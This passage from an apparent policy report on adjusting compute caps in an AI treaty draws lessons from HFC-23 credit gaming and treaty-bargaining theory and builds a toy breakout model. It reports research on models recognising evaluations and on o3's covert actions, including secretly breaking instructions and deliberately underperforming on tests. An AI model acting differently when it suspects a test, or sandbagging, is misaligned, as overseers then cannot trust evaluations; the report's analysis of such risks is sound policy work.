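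Russia had much weaker limits. Under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries, governments approved projects on their own territory. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a study of four Russian factories that earned 54 million credits. Three later lost their safeguards and the fourth never had any. After one factory began claiming credits, its generation rate for sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas, rose from 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent.

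The UN board suspended its HFC-23 rule in late 2010 and adopted a revision a year later, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The new rule limited the credited ratio to 1 per cent. Every factory with a recorded history had been above that, so the figure no longer depended on their past behaviour. CDM Watch had asked for 0.2 per cent. The new rule applied to a project only when it renewed its crediting period, so most factories kept earning credits under the old rule for some time.

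The European Union acted more bluntly. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in its carbon market from using these credits from 2013, except for a few months to cover 2012 emissions. The Commission argued that the high returns encouraged factories to make as much HCFC-22 as the scheme would credit, while countries were trying to phase out the gas under the Montreal Protocol.

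### Distorted measurements in AI

AI developers already have commercial reasons to influence their results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

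Testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score inflates the result even if every test is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of around 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Under a cap on capability, a developer would instead want its model to look weak to inspectors, and could submit the lowest of the 27 scores.

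Shah objected to Scher's estimates because developers tune models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Once faster measured progress lowered their cap, the same developers would have reason to make it look slower. This reversal matters for any index based on past data, because a jump or sudden slowdown in the index after a treaty took effect could come from the treaty itself.

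Models can also distort a measurement without their developers' help, if they recognise a test and behave differently in it. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Newer models probably do better, since Pachocki expects future ones to recognise tests more often.

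Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A treaty that raised its cap because of such a drop might be rewarding models for recognising tests.

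Developers often don't publish figures for training compute, and the figures they do publish may be incomplete. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report states that its cost figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. That disclosure was open and accurate, but a rule that counted experiments would need a different number. The choice of stages can also decide whether a model is legal. If a developer used 8 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²³ for post-training, it would be under a 10²⁴ cap on pre-training alone but over the same cap on both stages combined. Under the narrower cap, it would have a reason to classify as much work as possible as post-training.

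### Who gains from each error

If a cap falls as algorithms improve, developers near the limit have a motive to hide their improvements, and so do their governments. A company that hid its best method would keep the cap high for everyone and be the only one able to use the method.

Some parties would gain from the opposite error, so they may exaggerate how fast algorithms are improving. A cap far above the compute used to train today's largest models, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, mainly restrains countries with huge data centres, so a country with few chips loses little when the cap falls.

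If evidence of safety loosens the limit, the leading state gains by overstating progress on safety and the trailing state gains by denying it, as in the imagined dispute between the United States and China. These incentives can change during the agreement. If the trailing state caught up, it would start to find the evidence more convincing, and the former leader might become more cautious.

If the cap could rise only in the absence of incidents, developers would gain by not reporting them, and opponents of a higher cap would gain by staging them, a risk that Finke raises. The database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a staged incident could pass for ordinary misuse.

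Under an escalator clause, a party that wants a higher cap benefits from exaggerating a rival's build-up. It may not have to invent evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier AI chips have no known owner, so a government looking for a reason to escalate could assume that its rival had them. The rival, if it is outside the agreement, has an interest in understating its build-up, at least until the build-up is complete.

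| What moves the limit | Error that pays | Who gains | What discourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Hiding gains | Developers near the cap | A rival may publish the same method |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Exaggerating gains | Countries with few chips | Others can ask to see the result reproduced |
| A capability score | Making a model look weak | Developers near the cap | Customers want a strong model |
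| Safety evidence | Overstating progress | The leading state | It would also suffer from an accident |
| Safety evidence | Denying progress | The trailing state | It delays its own use of better AI |
| A rival's build-up | Exaggerating it | A party that wants to build more | Other members can build more too |

The restraints in the last column are all weak. The conflict between looking weak to inspectors and strong to customers is probably the most useful, but it disappears if a company keeps its best model for its own research.

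### Remedies and their limits

Outside measurement works best when the party under the limit cannot affect the instrument. After the credits ended, China and India reported that they were destroying nearly all their HFC-23. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples from five remote stations showed that emissions instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. They concluded that the cuts had not fully happened or that factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

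As with CFC-11, outsiders could use the same measurements to prove that the reported total was wrong, but not to check every country's share of it. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that emissions in 2023 were still five times the total that countries had reported for 2021. Eastern China accounted for about a third of the gap. The monitoring network cannot detect emissions from Russia, which reported about as much as China, or from India, which reported none.

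An AI treaty has no equivalent of the air samples, but outsiders can test any model on public sale and compare its ability with the compute its developer declared. A model far better than expected for that amount of compute would suggest unreported compute or a hidden improvement in algorithms. The comparison needs a good estimate of normal efficiency, though, and outsiders can't test models that a company never releases.

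Inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run and check that they get the same result, a measure Koopmanschap and Barten found in three of the eight proposals they compared. Repeating the work would expose a false compute figure for that run, but not experiments elsewhere. A technical body could avoid relying on developers' reports altogether by trying to replicate old models with less compute, although a failed attempt would be weak evidence that it can't be done.

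Using several indicators makes manipulation harder if their errors are independent. If each of three safety tests would wrongly pass a dangerous model one time in ten, requiring all three would cut the chance of a wrong pass to one in a thousand. But if the model passes because it recognises tests, it may well pass all three, and the chance stays close to one in ten. Requiring every indicator to agree before a cap rises is cautious, but it lets a state block the increase by spoiling just one. If every indicator had to agree before a cap fell, a developer hiding its progress could block the reduction in the same way.

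The carbon scheme already had outside certifiers. Audits are good at finding false figures, but the main problem was that the factories really had produced the gas. CDM Watch found the pattern because the monitoring reports were public and anyone could compare months. AI companies would not publish their training records, so only the treaty body's own staff could look for similar patterns, and they would need authority to question behaviour that broke no rule.

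A company's staff are the people most likely to know that it is hiding an improvement or reporting only favorable test results. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protection. This could work if the company's government wants the truth, but much less well if the government is helping to hide it. The treaty could offer informants asylum and money in another member state. Accusations made for a reward would need careful checking, and a rival could also plant false ones.

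Finally, developers have less time to prepare for a review if nobody knows its date in advance. The UN announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003 but used output up to the end of 2004 as the baseline, and Munnings and colleagues advise against announcing such a scheme while companies can still influence their baselines. AI negotiators could choose a baseline year that has already ended, then have the technical body pick later review dates at random. Surprise reviews would mainly prevent temporary changes, like the Chinese factory's shutdown in April 2008. They wouldn't stop a developer from keeping an improvement secret all year or a model from recognising a test.

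## When an adjustment rule keeps an agreement stable and when it brings on a crisis

Even if the numbers used to adjust a cap were accurate, the agreement would last only if each party preferred the new limit to breaking out. Political scientists have studied that choice mostly in trade and security treaties. Some argue that agreements last longer if governments can revise or temporarily escape them. Others stress that each revision gives governments a new reason to fight over the terms, and that a government that expects to grow weaker may prefer to act first.

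### The case for flexibility

Governments often sign a treaty without knowing who will gain most from it. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two risk-averse governments that can learn an agreement's effects only by trying it. They choose between one long agreement and a short one that they renegotiate later. The less sure they are about the division of gains, the more valuable a short first term is. But if outside events make it hard to tell what the agreement itself has done, they learn little from a trial, and renegotiating may not be worthwhile.

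The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its members planned regular review conferences, and some early fears, such as harm to European integration, proved groundless. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

An AI cap fits this model only partly. Governments would be very unsure of its effects, which favours a short first term. But if five years passed without a catastrophe, they could not tell whether the cap had prevented one or the danger had never existed. They might know little more at the renegotiation than when they signed.

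Trade agreements often contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that face unpredictable pressure from their own industries to block imports. A country under unusual pressure may break the rules for one period if it accepts a penalty, and its partner tolerates this because it may need the same clause later. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a country under severe pressure abandons the agreement.

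Rosendorff and Milner build on George Downs and David Rocke, who argued in 1995 that governments unsure of their own future politics should punish a violation for a limited time instead of ending cooperation for good. But milder punishment deters less, so the parties have to settle for a less demanding agreement.

Both arguments assume that a violation ends when the pressure does. A government can remove a tariff, but one that exceeded a compute cap for a year and paid a penalty would still have the model it trained.

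### What governments actually write

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studies a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. The typical agreement has a fixed term, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. According to the book's chapter on escape and withdrawal clauses, 19 per cent of agreements have an escape clause and 70 per cent allow withdrawal. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent of the sample, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limit on their duration.

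Uncertainty seems to be the main reason. Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, judged that 66 per cent of the 145 agreements in an earlier version of the sample dealt with uncertainty about future conditions and 27 per cent with a temptation to cheat. The shares for the 25 security agreements were similar, at 68 and 24 per cent. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and governments disliked risk more, and less common where such terms were more burdensome.

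These numbers show that governments like flexibility, but not that flexible agreements last longer, because the coders recorded what each text contained, not how the agreement turned out. In the introduction to the chapters on flexibility, Koremenos expects governments to break flexible agreements less often, but derives this from theory. The sample is also a weak guide to a cap on a dangerous technology. According to Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, most of the treaties have only two parties, and in a version of the sample with 142 treaties, more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause.

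We can also learn little from signed treaties about the agreements that governments never tried to make. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states bargain seriously only if they expect to be able to enforce the result. Where cheating looks impossible to stop, there may be no treaty to study.

### Shifting power

In Koremenos's 2001 model, governments renegotiate because they have learned something, while their bargaining power stays the same. Under an AI agreement, a rapid shift in power could create a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) names such problems as one of two main reasons why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. The other is that states hide their true strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other.

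Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, including preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival. Whether the two can reach a deal depends crucially on how fast power shifts. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 in total, of which 10 arrive this year, and the leader could secure 60 by breaking out now. Next year the rival will be strong enough to take 70 of the remaining 90, leaving the leader at most 20. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's 10, the leader would get only 30 by waiting, so it breaks out. If the rival were growing more slowly and could take only 35 next year, the leader could get up to 65 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. Powell concludes that if the shift is large and rapid enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise, and its rival can foresee this.

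A common cap can cause such a shift by itself. If the United States and China both had to stop at the same compute limit, Chinese developers could catch up, and the American lead would shrink. A higher cap for the United States would protect its lead, but in Fearon's 1998 model, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. Japan's objection to its smaller share under the naval ratios illustrates this danger.

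*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to AI and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the years before one state develops superintelligence. The post is about war, not treaty design, but a cap that let a rival catch up quickly would raise the same fear.

### Why lasting deals are hard to reach

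Repeated dealings make a promise easier to enforce, because a cheater has more future cooperation to lose. Fearon's 1998 paper shows that they can also make it harder to agree on terms, since a government that will live with a deal for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one. In the model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give way. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

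T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the yearly difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly cost of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. With x − y = 1, both costs at 5 and r = 0.1, the average wait is one year. If the states discount the future half as much, it doubles to two years. If having no agreement costs each of them only 1 a year, it rises to five.

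The model allows only two deals, and Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer if states can split the difference, as they easily could with a number of FLOP. Still, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) offers some support. It found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, though this may be because simple matters are both quick to settle and suited to short agreements.

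Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause makes the first agreement easier to reach, because the original division of gains no longer binds everyone forever. An indexed cap probably makes agreement harder. The parties would have to settle on a yearly rate whose effect compounds, so each would have good reason to fight over whether it should be 2 or 3.

The economist Thomas Schelling made a different argument for fixed limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he observed that rivals who cannot negotiate freely tend to settle on conspicuous stopping points. A rule against any poison gas is simple, but a rule allowing some gas leaves rivals to work out how much, where and under what circumstances. Once one side has gone past an obvious limit, there may be no other obvious place to stop.

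A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP stands out only because it is a round number. Drafters could keep the cap round and still follow algorithmic progress by cutting it tenfold every two years, to 10²³ and then 10²² FLOP. That is a cut of about 3.2-fold a year, close to the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume.

### A toy model of breakout

Finke suggests that one could model the leading governments as rational actors with numerical beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits and their chance of getting ahead, but describes these factors only in words. A toy model with invented numbers can at least show how moving a cap affects a government's temptation to leave the agreement.

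Each year, a party either stays in the agreement or breaks out. Staying is worth v a year, and the party values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's. If it breaks out, it makes a one-time gain G but loses the agreement's benefits from next year on. Those are worth dv + d²v + d³v + …, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The party therefore stays as long as

G ≤ dv/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9 and v = 1, the bound is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

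Suppose a party's gain from breaking out starts at 1 and, under a fixed cap, triples each year as better algorithms make a banned training run more valuable. After two years the gain is 9, and the party is indifferent between staying and leaving. After three years it is 27, and the party leaves. An indexed cap that falls as fast as algorithms improve keeps the gain at 1. The table also shows an index set too low and one interrupted by a veto.

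| Year | Gain under a fixed cap | Gain if the cap falls threefold a year | Gain if the cap falls only twofold a year | Gain if a veto stops the threefold cuts in years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 (leaves) | 1 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 5.1 | 9 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 6 | – | 1 | 11.4 (leaves) | 9 |

An index that is too slow delays the breakout by three years without preventing it. After two vetoed cuts, the party is indifferent between staying and leaving, and a third veto would drive it out. Even if the threefold cuts resume in year 4, the gain stays at 9, so any small shock could end the agreement. To return to safety, the parties would have to make up the missed cuts with a single ninefold cut, which they would probably find much harder to accept than the two they had just failed to make.

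The model also gives a range for the penalty in an escape clause. Suppose the cap is indexed correctly, but in one unusual year the gain jumps to 12. A party that uses the clause keeps the 12, pays the penalty and remains in an agreement whose future is worth 9. It will prefer this to a breakout if the penalty is below 9. In an ordinary year, when the gain is 1, it won't use the clause if the penalty is above 1. Drafters would therefore want a penalty between 1 and 9. But if the party kept the AI model it had trained, its rivals might value the agreement less from then on, which would narrow the range for them.

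If the party is more patient and d rises to 0.95, the bound more than doubles to 19, but under a fixed cap the party still leaves in year 3 because the gain is then 27. The growth of the gain matters more. Nobody knows what a breakout would be worth, and tripling every year may be far too fast. In the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. With the original d, if the gain rose by 1 a year instead of tripling, the party would not leave until year 9.

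Two simplifications favour the indexed cap. The first is the assumption that the index holds the gain from breaking out at 1. A lower training limit reduces that gain only if the party also has less hardware for a banned run, so an index that left large data centres intact might not have this effect. The second is the assumption that the yearly value of the agreement, v, stays the same, when it could fall if a shrinking cap prevented useful work. However, v could fall a long way before the party left, because with the gain at 1 the party stays as long as v is above about 0.11.

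The model also leaves out foresight. If each party expects the other to leave in year 3, it has a reason to leave in year 2, and the other, expecting that, has a reason to leave in year 1. Fearon thinks such reasoning matters little in practice, because it can break down once the parties are unsure when the end will come. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes an index hard to set, but it could therefore help hold a fixed cap together.

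### Which way the default points

Raising a cap lets each party do more without requiring it to, but lowering one takes something away, perhaps from a project already under way. Each party then has to trust that the others are giving up as much. The threat of leaving also helps mainly governments that want a higher limit, since they can withdraw and train whatever they like. A government that wants a lower limit gains nothing by withdrawing, and if it restrains itself alone it falls behind.

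A default of no change favours the looser limit. It stops formal increases, but algorithms keep improving, so a government that wants less restraint gets some of it by doing nothing. MIRI's emergency orders also favour the looser limit, because they lapse after thirty days and the higher threshold returns.

A treaty could instead lower the cap on schedule unless the parties agreed to stop, or let all limits expire unless they agreed to continue:

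| If the parties disagree | Effect on the limit | Who has to persuade the other side | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | FLOP stay fixed, permitted capability rises | The side that wants a tighter limit | The gain from breaking out grows |
| The cap falls on schedule | Permitted capability stays about level, if the rate is right | The side that wants a looser limit | A cut that is too deep drives a member out |
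| The agreement expires | No limit remains | The side that wants any limit | Developers prepare for the end date |

An automatic cut also gives negotiators a deadline, but it would press governments to bargain only if they could not easily postpone it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, according to Fearon, governments made their key concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to run out. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves had little effect. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let even the American deadline pass three times.

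One objection is that powerful states will not sign such a treaty. Under a two-member agreement, each government would give the other the power to insist on every future cut, without knowing how much it would lose from them. Koremenos's findings suggest that governments facing that much uncertainty prefer short commitments. The country with the most chips would probably have the most to lose. The Montreal Protocol's automatic 50 per cent cut is only a partial precedent, because two-thirds of the parties could have stopped it and industry soon found substitutes.

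The drafters could make the offer easier to accept by limiting the number of automatic cuts. In the toy model, three threefold cuts hold the gain at 1 until year 3. If the parties then agree on nothing further, the gain reaches 9 in year 5 and the party leaves in year 6, three years later than under a fixed cap. Governments would know in advance the lowest cap they could face without consenting again, here a twenty-seventh of the original.

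They could also allow withdrawal after a long notice period. According to studies summarised in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), this should attract more members, because each has a way out and none can leave suddenly. Helfer reports that treaties most often require six or twelve months' notice. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. But notice protects the other members only if a departing government gives it, and a government whose gain from breaking out was above the bound might start a secret training run instead.

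A third concession would let either government suspend a single cut, as long as the other could do the same and both made up the missed cut later. In the toy model, one suspension raises the gain from 1 to 3, well below the bound of 9. The catch-up is essential because without it a second suspension, even many years after the first, would bring the gain to 9.
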